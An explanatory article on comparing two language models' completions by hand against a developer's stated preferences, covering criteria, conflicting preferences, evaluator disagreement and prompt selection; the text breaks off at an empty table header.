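# Comparing two language models' completions against stated preferences by hand: criteria, wins, losses and ties, and the limits of judgement

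## The task: two models, the same prompts and a set of preferences

Pairwise comparison is a way of evaluating language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two models receive the same request, and a person reads both answers and decides which is better by some standard. In one version of the task, someone else has stated preferences about how a model should answer, and the reader, here called the reviewer, decides which model's answers fit those preferences better. The comparison can easily go wrong if a word like "better" changes meaning along the way, so a few terms need defining first.

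A prompt is the text that a person gives to a model, and a completion is the text that the model produces in response. Lambert (2025) uses both words this way in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. The term "completion" comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. At that stage, it can do little except continue the text it receives. Lambert shows how one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

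A pair is the two models' completions to one prompt. The reviewer sees them labelled Response 1 and Response 2. These labels refer to positions on the page, while Model A and Model B refer to the models themselves. The reviewer's verdict on each pair is a win, a loss or a tie for Model B.

The reviewer judges completions against a set of stated preferences, called the sample preferences. These may be written statements, example pairs with the preferred completion marked, or both. The reviewer uses them to write a criterion, a plain-language interpretation of the preferences that stays fixed once judging starts. Fit is how well a completion satisfies that criterion. A correct, well-written completion can still fit badly, and a reviewer may dislike one that fits perfectly.

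### When the task arises

One reason to compare two models is a change in training. Lambert divides the later training of language models into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches a model to respond in a question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning uses choices between completions to adjust style and other qualities that are hard to put into numbers. The third method rewards the model on tasks where a program can check the result. A developer can check directly whether preference fine-tuning changed a model as intended by sending the same prompts to the versions from before and after the training and reading their completions.

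Lambert gives a real example from two versions of a smaller Tülu 3 model. The prompt was "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The version without preference training wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The version with preference training wrote a definition, a numbered list of five items with bold labels, a list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. The second completion is much longer, even though the training method included a control on length. Lambert finds similar information in both. A developer who wanted an organised overview would consider the change an improvement, but one who wanted brevity would conclude that the training had failed.

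The other occasion is a choice between products. A firm that needs a model to answer customers' letters may be choosing between two from different makers, know nothing about how either was trained, and care about only a few qualities. Many people already do something like this informally. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), 82% of the 51 people surveyed had tried models on their own prompts. The procedure is the same as for a check on training, but a win for Model B no longer means that anything has improved.

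### Where the method comes from

The psychologist Louis L. Thurstone gave the comparison of pairs its theory in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, dealt with weights and shades of grey, but also with handwriting specimens and children's drawings, whose excellence no instrument can measure. His first requirement was a specification of what the judge is to compare. He then supposed that a specimen makes a somewhat different impression on the same judge from one occasion to the next, with the impressions scattered around a most common value. Two specimens that lie far apart in excellence will then nearly always come out in the same order, while two that lie close together will sometimes change places. The share of judgements that goes each way therefore carries information about the distance between them. In the simplest case, where impressions of every specimen scatter equally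 and independently, the distance is

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgements in favour of specimen 1. The unit is the standard deviation of the impressions. An even split gives x₁₂ = 0 and a distance of 0, while a share of 84% gives an x₁₂ of about 1 and a distance of about 1.4 units.

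A reviewer comparing two language models answers the same form of question that Thurstone used and, as he required, must know what the question is about. But the reviewer may call a tie, which Thurstone did not allow, and typically judges each pair only once, whereas his formula needs many judgements of the same pair. The reviewer also does not use his scale.

Researchers training language models asked the same kind of question, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to a broad range of requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. About 40 contractors, called labellers, compared the completions. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine completions. A ranking of K completions contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking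 gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a second model on these comparisons to predict which completion a labeller would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward in training InstructGPT.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the training had worked by again having people compare completions, using prompts from customers whose requests had not been used in training. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. The models are long out of date, but developers still use this design when they compare a model's completions on fresh prompts before and after preference training.

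InstructGPT's labellers worked from written instructions and also used their own judgement about what a customer had probably wanted. Ouyang and colleagues described the outcome as alignment with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers. A reviewer who works from somebody else's sample preferences has less freedom than those labellers, because the reviewer's own taste, however well informed, is not part of the standard.

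### Why there is no answer key

A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Two people who mark the same answers should arrive at the same score, and if they don't, one of them has made a mistake. There is no such list of answers for judging how well a completion fits a set of preferences. A request for a letter of condolence has many acceptable completions, and which of two letters is better depends on the preferences in force, so a change in preferences can reverse the verdict on the same two letters. Lambert makes a related point about preference training data, where the preferred completion need only be better than the one it is compared with, and both may be correct or both wrong.

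Writing an ideal completion for every prompt, to use as an answer key, would be laborious because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. It would not settle much either, since the reviewer would face the same question in deciding which of two completions came closer to the ideal.

Ouyang and colleagues looked beyond benchmarks for a more practical reason. Public data sets lean towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also trained GPT-3 models on two large collections of public tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

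The lack of an answer key also makes it hard to prove that one method of judging is better than another. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that every method of measuring quality is also a definition of quality, so none can act as a neutral check on the rest. Thurstone acknowledged in *The Measurement of Value* that his own method's unit of measurement is "frankly subjective", though he added that the method has formal checks of internal consistency. Similarly, a reviewer comparing two language models can test whether verdicts agree with one another, but has no answer key to show whether they are right.

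### Why compare two texts instead of scoring each alone

A reviewer who sees both completions together can compare them directly, without a scale. If the reviewer instead gave each completion a mark out of ten and compared the averages, they would have to make sure a seven meant the same thing from the first text to the last.

Yang and colleagues tested the two approaches with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They had instructed a language model to write answers at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Each lawyer scored answers on some tasks against a rubric, a list of points to award or deduct, and compared answers two at a time on others. The lawyers put the intended better answer first in 66.9% of cases when comparing and 54.2% when scoring, where guessing would give 50%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

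Some of that lead may be due to length, because the better answers were mostly longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further pairs and had lawyers judge them. If extra length helps the better answer as much as missing length hurts it, about 66% of the preference above chance was associated with length. The researchers do not call this a bias outright, since a thorough legal answer may need to be longer, but the 66.9% cannot be attributed entirely to recognising quality.

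Translators show a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professionals judge each machine translation in several ways, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the translators marked errors in one translation at a time, agreement was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. When they picked the better of two, it was only 0.24 for both. When they saw two translations side by side and also marked the errors in each, it rose to 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German. This suggests that comparing completions side by side works best when the reviewer also marks the errors in each.

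*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise reports that eight people judging image captions were faster and more consistent when comparing pairs than when giving direct ratings. The study first converted the ratings into comparisons so that it could compare the two methods fairly.

There is also evidence against comparing texts in pairs, though it concerns language models as reviewers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes models told to assess only whether a text did what the prompt asked. They tended to favour assertive, wordy or flattering texts when comparing pairs, but were much steadier when scoring each text alone, and often gave identical marks to texts that differed only in manner. Irrelevant differences are as easy to see side by side as relevant ones, and there is no obvious reason why people would be immune to that.

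Comparison also loses information about how well each completion fits a preference. If one completion reaches the answer in its third paragraph and the other in its fourth, the first may win under a preference for early answers, but the verdict won't show that neither fits it well. Yang and colleagues concede that rubrics have an advantage here, because they can show why one text came out ahead of another.

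### In what sense the judgement is qualitative

The work is qualitative because the reviewer reads the two completions and explains in writing how each meets or misses the criterion. The verdict summarizes that explanation. The reviewer then tallies the verdicts over all the prompts.

Social scientists call this second step "quantitizing". *On quantitizing revisited* uses an older definition of the term as the conversion of qualitative data into numbers, typically by attaching codes to passages of text. "Win", "loss" and "tie" are codes of that sort. The conversion is legitimate, but it doesn't make a careless reading more rigorous, and it can hide details. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, a guide for editors and researchers, warns that low counts can overshadow important insights, especially in small data sets. In a comparison of two models, a completion that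 flagrantly breaks a preference and one that barely breaks it may each count as a single loss, so the written reasons are needed to distinguish them.

### The running example

An invented example will make the steps concrete. No real models or completions lie behind it, and all its figures are made up.

A developer has put a language model through preference training. Model A is the model before that training and Model B is the model after it. Both have answered the same 20 prompts, which gives 20 pairs. The developer hands them to a reviewer and asks whether Model B's completions fit the sample preferences better than Model A's do. Three of the preferences are in writing:

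- P1: begin with the answer.
- P2: say plainly what is uncertain.
- P3: give no unrequested moral advice.

The wording is invented, but the concerns are familiar. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, which P1 and P2 together would discourage. Their labellers also marked, yes or no, whether a completion expressed a moral judgement.

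The developer also supplies two example pairs. Each consists of a prompt and two completions, with the developer's preferred completion marked but no explanation of the choice. In both pairs the preferred completion is the shorter one, but none of the three written preferences mentions length.

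## What the sample preferences require and what they leave open

The reviewer in the running example has three sentences and two marked pairs of completions to work from, and has to settle what they mean before applying them to 20 new pairs. Some questions are small, such as whether a greeting before the answer breaks P1, but others can reverse a verdict. It is best to answer them before reading the new pairs, since a reviewer who interprets a preference with two completions in view may read it in favour of the one they like.

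### Written statements

A written preference names the quality that counts. P1, for example, directs the reviewer to where the answer comes, and away from tone or spelling. But a written preference usually leaves open how far the quality extends. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to minimise harm, which may cover only physical harm or also harm to feelings and reputation. Similarly, "moral advice" in P3 may mean only remarks about right and wrong, or it may also include "drink responsibly" at the end of an answer about wine. Two careful reviewers who read P3 differently will disagree about every completion that ends like that.

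He and colleagues measured how often interpretations of real rules differ. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a list of principles for choosing between responses. Five language models then judged whether responses to real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of cases. Only one of the five models had to dissent for a case to count as disagreement, and people might interpret the rules more consistently than models do, but some rules clearly left more room for interpretation than others.

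The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and told the models how to read them: narrowly, broadly, or by one of ten finer maxims borrowed from legal interpretation. They measured disagreement as entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of judges giving each answer. Entropy is 0 when all five agree and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. Disagreement was highest, or close to highest, when the models had no instruction on how to read the rule. The gain depended on the rule, however. Many of the maxims helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

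Statements about form leave less room for judgement. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published rules, including OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Under one statement in the Model Spec, refusals should be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. Ahmed and colleagues found this statement straightforward to evaluate.

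The judge models had more trouble with a statement on preventing imminent harm, which also asks the model to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, a user whose friend lay unconscious beside a pool asked for the steps of CPR while waiting for an ambulance. Three models gave the steps, and all the judges marked all three responses as non-compliant. This verdict followed the statement's wording but defeated its purpose. A reviewer who asks the developer what each preference is for is more likely to notice when the wording and the purpose conflict.

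### Example pairs

An example pair shows a preference applied to a real choice, with the detail that a general statement omits, but it records only the choice. Suppose in the developer's first example pair, a user asks how long to boil an egg. The preferred completion is "About ten minutes for a firm yolk." The other discusses egg sizes and altitude for three sentences before giving the time. In the second pair, a user asks how to convert miles to kilometres, and the preferred completion is "Multiply by 1.6." The other explains where the mile came from before giving the same number.

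"Begin with the answer", "be short" and "leave out the background" would each explain both choices. The two examples can't distinguish between these rules, because in each pair the same completion follows all three. P1 is already in writing, so the examples don't prove that the developer cares about length. But the developer may have added them to convey something missing from the written list, so length may still matter.

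A further example can show which of two rules matters more if following one means breaking the other. One completion might give the answer first but run to 200 words, while the other gives it last but takes only 40. If the developer prefers the long one, the position of the answer matters more than length, but length might still matter. To find out, the reviewer needs a pair in which both completions begin with the answer and give the same information, but one is shorter. If the developer prefers the shorter one, brevity matters in its own right.

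In OpenAI's Model Spec, as Ahmed and colleagues reproduce it, an additional example can greatly change how a reader understands the statement on when a model should ask a clarifying question. In one example, a user wants to know who is on the roster of "the giants", and the good response is to ask which of three sports teams the user means. That example alone suggests that a model should ask whenever a request is ambiguous. In another, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, a name shared by cities in New York and Minnesota. The bad response is to ask which city the user means, and the good one is to answer for New York and invite a correction. According to the written statement, a model should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking, but a reader could hardly predict both examples from that.

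Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to recover the reasons behind 18,319 choices made on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two chatbots. They asked GPT-4o, a language model, what preferences could explain each choice, and it usually gave two. They then showed 50 people some of the same pairs, with the preferred response marked, and asked why somebody had preferred it. Participants could select several reasons from a list, and they selected GPT-4o's over 70% of the time. This makes the explanations plausible, but the participants were guessing at other people's reasons, just as GPT-4o was. A reviewer who can ask the developer has a much better source for the reasons behind the sample preferences.

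### Descriptions of a user's values

Sometimes the person who commissions a comparison describes the user instead of the completions, for example as someone who values independence and plain speaking. This gives the reviewer a general direction and can apply to situations that no list of rules anticipated. The reviewer still has to decide almost everything else, including which features of a text would show respect for the user's independence.

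Judging responses by a description like this requires an intermediate step. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a response favoured each of two values from a list of more than 3,000. Asking a model directly for a score gave unreliable results, so they had it first write a range of ways to answer the prompt, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then match each response to the nearest.

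A reviewer can do something similar by hand. For a user who values independence, a completion that sets out the options and their drawbacks would rank near the top, and one that tells the user what to do near the bottom. The developer can check such descriptions much more easily than a single word like "independence".

Even a familiar word may need this treatment. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the meaning of "concise" varied with the topic. In computing, it included compact code as well as short replies.

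### When preferences conflict

Suppose a user writes, "I've cut down on coffee and now I get a headache every afternoon. Is that why?" Response 1 begins, "Yes, the headaches come from cutting down on coffee, and they will stop within a week." Response 2 begins, "Headaches can come from poor sleep, stress, eyestrain and several other things, and a description like this can't separate them. Less coffee is a likely cause." Response 1 does better on P1 because it answers at once, while Response 2 does better on P2 because it expresses uncertainty about a cause that nobody could know from that message. Neither contains moral advice.

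*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases precisely. Each preference is scored +1 if Response 1 satisfies it better, −1 if Response 2 does, and 0 if there is no difference. There is consensus if at least one score is non-zero and all the non-zero scores have the same sign, conflict if both +1 and −1 occur, and indifference if every score is 0. The headache pair scores +1, −1 and 0, which is a conflict.

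The developer has not asked for the impossible. "Probably, though poor sleep or eyestrain could also explain it" would satisfy P1 and P2 together. The conflict arises because neither model wrote that, and the reviewer has to choose between the completions that exist. P1, P2 and P3 form a list without an order of priority, so they give no verdict here. Suppose that Model B wrote Response 2. The verdict then depends on how the reviewer combines the preferences:

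| Way of combining | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One preference for each response, no difference on P3 | Tie |
| Strict priority, P1 first | P1 decides for Response 1 | Loss |
| Strict priority, P2 first | P2 decides for Response 2 | Win |
| Overall judgement | The reviewer weighs a late answer against false certainty | Depends on the reviewer |

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this choice matters on real data. In constitutional preference reconstruction, a language model writes principles that might explain people's choices between responses, and researchers check how well the principles predict other choices that were held back. Clifford and colleagues kept each list of principles the same and changed only how they were combined. Under majority vote, each applicable principle counted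 once. Under strict priority, the applicable principle with the best record decided alone. Under overall judgement, a language model read the whole list and chose.

Overall judgement and majority vote picked the same response only 73.4% of the time. The researchers then improved the lists by discarding weak principles and rewriting doubtful ones with the help of cases where they had succeeded or failed. Agreement rose to 78.4%. The share of people's choices that each method predicted, where guessing would give 50%, was as follows:

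| Way of combining | Original principles | Improved principles |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement by a model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Strict priority | 60.1% | 62.5% |

With the original principles, overall judgement predicted people's choices best. Clifford and colleagues attribute part of that lead to the judge model relying on its own preferences where the principles were vague. With better principles, the lead over majority vote shrank to less than the margin of error. A human reviewer who judges overall can do the same as the judge model, and the verdicts may then look sensible but depend little on the developer's preferences.

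Majority vote is easy to check, but it gives every preference the same weight and counts overlapping ones twice. With only three preferences, it will also produce many ties. Strict priority avoids these problems, though a trivial difference on the top preference can outweigh a serious breach of another. For a short list like the developer's, strict priority seems the best of the three methods if only clear differences count. The developer should set the order. If the developer can't be reached, the reviewer should choose an order, write it down and report it with the result.

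Rewriting the preferences can't remove the problem entirely. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but probably creates more conflict, while making principles more specific reduces conflict but may increase indifference.

The researchers also examined two public collections of human choices about the safety of responses, using GPT-4o to decide which response each of 21 general principles supported. Even when the principles agreed, people had chosen the other response 28.9% of the time in one collection and 14.4% in the second. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such cases as misreading or ignoring the text. That seems too harsh, since the researchers had borrowed the principles from elsewhere and the people choosing had not worked from them. A more cautious conclusion is that a plausible list written afterwards may differ from the standard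 people applied.

### Fit, quality, truth and taste

Judging models by fit to the stated preferences instead of general quality can change which one comes out ahead. Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked the models on Chatbot Arena twice, once on all the choices and once on only those that conciseness helped to explain. GPT-4 came first overall but third for conciseness, where the weaker GPT-3.5 came first. PaLM 2 fell from sixth to fourteenth. These models are old, but the same can happen with any pair.

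The reviewer's own taste is harder to notice, because it feels like a perception of quality. Reviewers can check for it by naming the listed preference behind each reason. "Response 2 buries the answer under background" falls under P1, but "Response 2 sounds stiff" matches nothing on the developer's list, so it can't support a verdict. If no listed preference separates the completions, the verdict is a tie, even if the reviewer likes one much more.

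Factual correctness differs from taste because nearly everyone who states preferences takes it for granted, but it is not in P1, P2 or P3. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Response 1 is "Sydney." Response 2 is "Sydney is the largest city, and people often take it for the capital. The capital is Canberra." Response 1 is false, but it begins with an answer, omits no real uncertainty and gives no moral advice, so it fits the written preferences better.

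The reviewer could read "the answer" in P1 as "the correct answer", which would reverse the verdict. That is defensible if the criterion states it in advance, but a developer who saw Model B losing could not then tell whether it had become less direct or less accurate. It is cleaner to keep the verdict on fit and note the error separately. The number of errors should always appear beside the wins and losses.

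### Three more hard pairs

P2 asks the model to say what is uncertain, so a disclaimer that a reviewer could paste unchanged into a completion on another subject should earn no credit. For example, a user asks whether a second-hand car with 90,000 miles on it will last another five years. Response 1 predicts that it will and adds, "Please note that no prediction is ever completely certain." Response 2 also predicts that it will, but explains that this depends on the state of the gearbox, which the user hasn't described. Both responses mention uncertainty, but they aren't equal on P2 because only Response 2 says what is uncertain.

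Refusals create a different difficulty, because a completion with almost no content has little in it that could break a rule. The Model Spec includes an example in which a shopkeeper asks what shoplifting methods to look out for. If Response 1 is "I can't help with that" and Response 2 opens with background on retail losses, lists the methods and ends by remarking that stealing is wrong, a reviewer who only counts breaches would find that neither begins with the answer and that Response 2 also breaks P3. The refusal would therefore win, even though it told the shopkeeper nothing about shoplifting methods.

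The reviewer can avoid this by treating a late answer as a smaller breach of P1 than no answer, and by giving a refusal no credit for avoiding faults that only an answer could contain. The comparison changes when both models refuse. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, a user asked for a message to trick a named person into entering personal details on a fake job application. GPT-4.1 declined in one short sentence, while two other models lectured the user. The short refusal would fit P3 better.

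Zhang and colleagues describe a related limit in the Model Spec. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, and every OpenAI model tested refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, yet all the responses were judged compliant. A standard that only separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones can't be used to rank two acceptable ones.

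The same thing happens when two completions both fail. A user asks for a message cancelling dinner with a friend. Both models write the message immediately and add unrequested moral advice. Response 1 adds a sentence about honesty, and Response 2 adds a paragraph about the duties of friendship. If P3 is a rule that a completion either keeps or breaks, the verdict is a tie. If breaches come in degrees, Response 1 fits better. Either reading is reasonable, but the reviewer has to use the same one throughout. Under the second reading, the reviewer should also note that both completions broke P3.

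### What has to hold before more wins mean closer alignment

The developer wants to move from a set of verdicts to a conclusion about Model B. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The criterion expresses what the sample preferences require.
2. Each verdict follows from the criterion and the two completions, and from nothing else.
3. The prompts resemble the requests on which the developer wants the preferences met.
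4. The pairs matter equally, so a win on one can make up for a loss on another.
5. Model B has more wins than losses.
6. Therefore, Model B's completions align more closely with the sample preferences than Model A's do.

A vague criterion undermines the premise that verdicts follow from the criterion alone. A criterion that copies out P1, P2 and P3 is faithful to the developer's words, but it permits a win, a loss or a tie on the headache pair, so the verdict has to come partly from the reviewer. If this affected verdicts at random, it would mostly make the difference between the models harder to see. A consistent taste is worse, because a reviewer who likes confident prose will decide one unclear pair after another in favour of the more confident model, so the count will measure confidence.

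A precise criterion can still misstate what the developer wants. If the criterion is "The shorter completion wins", any two reviewers who can count words will reach the same verdicts, but the developer may not want the shorter completion, in which case the argument's first premise is false. Every decision that makes the criterion more exact carries some risk of this kind, so the reviewer should confirm as many of these decisions as possible with the developer.

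### How differently evaluators read the same text

Even a long and detailed text can be read in different ways. Zhang and colleagues gave three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the complete Model Spec and 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1% of the responses as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges beyond what chance would produce, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

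The researchers checked some of the disagreements between judges and attributed most to interpretation rather than oversight. No judge was consistently the strictest. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided it. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. In another, a response described a simplified method for assessing loans and presented it as educational. Claude 4 Sonnet found that sufficient, but o3 wanted a statement that the model was not a licensed financial adviser.

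Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompts to force a choice between two values, so everyday requests would probably produce less disagreement. The result is still relevant to the running example, because a reviewer most needs guidance on pairs where the preferences conflict.

Judges would sometimes disagree even if they interpreted the preferences the same way. Clifford and colleagues had language models decide which of two responses a given principle supported. Different models agreed about 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with its own earlier decisions only about 81% of the time. The eight-point gap is a better estimate of how much disagreement comes from different interpretations than the full 27% of cases on which models disagreed.

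There is less evidence about people. Ahmed and colleagues asked three paid annotators to mark 60 responses as compliant or not with a statement from the Model Spec. Kappa for the three pairs of annotators was 0.226, 0.014 and −0.023, so two of the pairs agreed about as often as expected by chance. The researchers attribute the low values to the data, because most responses were compliant and kappa can be low when nearly every label is the same. They also note that, on average, the annotators agreed with the judge models at least as well as with one another, but this is weak support for the judge models because the annotators agreed so little. The sample of 60 responses also contained too few violations to show whether the annotators understood the statements in the same way.

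*SpecEval*'s result contrasts sharply with that of *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), in which three expert annotators and a language model judged 1,200 responses against individual specifications, making more than 24,000 judgements. Kappa between the annotators and the model was 0.86, which shows that judgements against a written standard can be highly consistent. It doesn't show how well the annotators agreed with one another, because they divided the responses among themselves. The two studies also differ in their annotators, responses and number of judgements, so we can't tell from them which of these caused the difference in results.

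### Writing the criterion down

The reviewer should write the criterion in terms of what a reader can see in a completion, and include a decision on each borderline case that has already come to mind. For the running example, it might read:

- **P1:** The first sentence gives the answer or begins the text that the user requested. "Probably" and "nobody knows" count as answers. A greeting or general background before the answer is a breach, and giving no answer is a larger one.
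- **P2:** The completion identifies the particular claim that is in doubt. A disclaimer that would suit any completion earns no credit. P2 doesn't apply if nothing is in doubt.
- **P3:** Moral advice means telling users what is right or wrong to do. Practical warnings, including "drink responsibly", don't count.
- **Order:** P2 decides first, then P1, then P3. A difference counts only if the reviewer can point to it in the text. If both completions break a preference, the smaller breach fits better.
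- **Refusals:** A refusal gives no answer under P1 and earns no credit under P2 or P3, unless both models refuse.
- **Not counted:** Length, formatting, style and general quality. Factual errors go in a separate note.
- **Tie:** No preference separates the completions.

Several of these lines go beyond what the developer wrote. The reviewer chose the order of priority and decided to ignore length, though the two example pairs don't show whether length matters. The reviewer should mark such lines as assumptions and send them to the developer, ideally with further example pairs that would settle the question.

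Next, the reviewer and a second person each apply the criterion to a few pairs from outside the 20, without discussing it, and the reviewer rewrites any line they read differently. If the reviewer adjusted the criterion using the 20 pairs, it could drift towards whichever model the reviewer had begun to favour. Clifford and colleagues similarly improved their principles on different examples from the ones they later used for testing.

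After the trial, the reviewer dates the criterion and stops changing it. A pair may still raise a question nobody foresaw. He et al. describe how courts deal with this by following their earlier rulings, and a reviewer can similarly record each new decision and apply it to every later pair of the same kind. If a decision would have changed an earlier verdict, the reviewer judges all 20 pairs again under the amended criterion.

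## Choosing prompts, hiding the models' names and judging one pair

In the running example, the reviewer has a dated criterion and the developer has 20 pairs ready. How the developer chose the prompts and collected the completions can favour one model before the reviewer reads anything. A reviewer who receives finished pairs should ask how each step was done, and one who prepares the comparison alone should take the steps in the order below.

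### Choosing the prompts

The person preparing the comparison should choose the prompts before either model has answered them. The best source is usually a log of real requests, sampled at random. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) drew 60 advice-seeking scenarios at random from a set of 500 for people to judge. They published the seed, a number that lets anyone repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked the scenarios by hand.

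Yang and colleagues instead selected their 30 legal tasks from a collection of 100 to balance difficulty, area of practice and type of task. A balanced selection includes rare kinds of request that a small random draw could miss, but the mix no longer matches real use. With only 20 prompts, a sensible compromise is to fix the number of each kind and then draw at random within each.

If there is no log, someone has to write the prompts. Itzhak and colleagues list seven ways people vary test prompts: the type of task, its difficulty, the real-life setting, the role or audience, how much the prompt leaves unsaid, how strict its constraints are, and whether it supplies material to work from. How much a prompt leaves unsaid is especially relevant to P2. "Why didn't my bread rise?" leaves the cause open, but adding "I forgot the yeast" supplies it, so a set of prompts like the longer one could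 hardly test whether a model admits uncertainty.

The prompts must also not overlap with the sample preferences or any training data. The developer's example pairs concern boiling an egg and converting miles to kilometres, so the 20 prompts should include neither question. The reviewer used those pairs to write the criterion, and the developer may have used them to train Model B. If so, Model B could repeat a preferred completion without having learned the preference behind it. A close paraphrase, such as a question about soft-boiled eggs, has the same problem. Only the developer can search the training data. When the models come from outside makers, the people comparing them cannot check for overlap, so newly written prompts are safer than published ones.

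The prompts should include some on which the preferences make no difference. If a user asks for a sentence to be translated into French, both models will probably begin with the translation, with no uncertainty to express and no moral advice. Users send many such requests, and leaving them out would make the difference between the models look larger than it is in use. These prompts also help check the reviewer, since someone who keeps finding a winner between two nearly identical translations must be judging by something other than the criterion.

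### How choosing examples afterwards produces a false result

Suppose two models each open with background instead of the answer in a random 30% of their completions. A developer who is tired of Model A's slow openings collects the prompts that produced them and sends the same prompts to Model B. All of Model A's saved completions break P1, but only about 30% of Model B's do. Model B looks much better only because of how the developer chose the prompts.

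Asking Model A for fresh completions would solve the problem here, because its rate of slow openings would return to 30%. If Model A had particular trouble with those prompts, fresh completions would solve only part of the problem, because the set would contain prompts that Model A handles badly and few that Model B handles badly.

Choosing pairs after the verdicts is worse. If coin tosses decided 100 pairs, Model B would win about 50 of them, and a presentation of 20 "telling examples" could consist entirely of wins. Few people would do that knowingly, but it is easy to do something similar by accident. A developer tries 20 prompts, is disappointed, decides that the prompts were poor and writes 20 more. If the models are equal and there are no ties, the chance that Model B wins at least 14 of 20 pairs is about 5.8%. The chance that this happens in at least one of five batches is

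1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵ ≈ 0.26

A reader who sees only the best batch will take a one-in-four accident for a rarer one.

A reviewer can have good reasons to drop a pair, such as a duplicate prompt or a completion cut short by a technical fault. The reviewer should write down the permitted reasons in advance, apply them without knowing which model would benefit, and report every pair dropped. Examples chosen afterwards can still illustrate a result if the reviewer also reports the full count and explains how they were chosen.

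### What happens in informal tests

People who compare models for their own use rarely follow such a procedure. Itzhak and colleagues studied how people try models on their own prompts and judge the completions by personal standards, which they call vibe-testing. They surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, 92% of whom used AI tools daily. Nearly all were AI specialists or had other technical backgrounds, so the answers describe enthusiasts better than the general public. Most commonly, respondents tried tasks from their own work and compared completions side by side. 92% said they looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with the way they work. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

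The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Each had to name a specific model, describe at least one concrete test and contain a qualitative judgement. The testers varied in what they asked and what they valued in the answer. Because the researchers chose the 40 for concreteness and variety, the collection shows how people test models, but not how common each habit is or which models are better.

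Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether these two choices could change the winner. They took 100 programming problems from each of two public collections and invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. For each user, they weighted qualities such as clarity from 1 to 5. A language model rewrote every problem as each user might phrase it. As a control, the researchers also made rewrites that changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

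For each version of a problem, they compared the completions of two models. If only one model's code passed the tests, that model won. Otherwise, judge models compared the completions on seven qualities from the user's point of view, and the weights determined the overall winner. In one match, GPT-5.1 faced GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that anyone can download. GPT-5.1's win rates on the first collection of problems were as follows, with ties making up at most 3% of the verdicts in any cell:

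| Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
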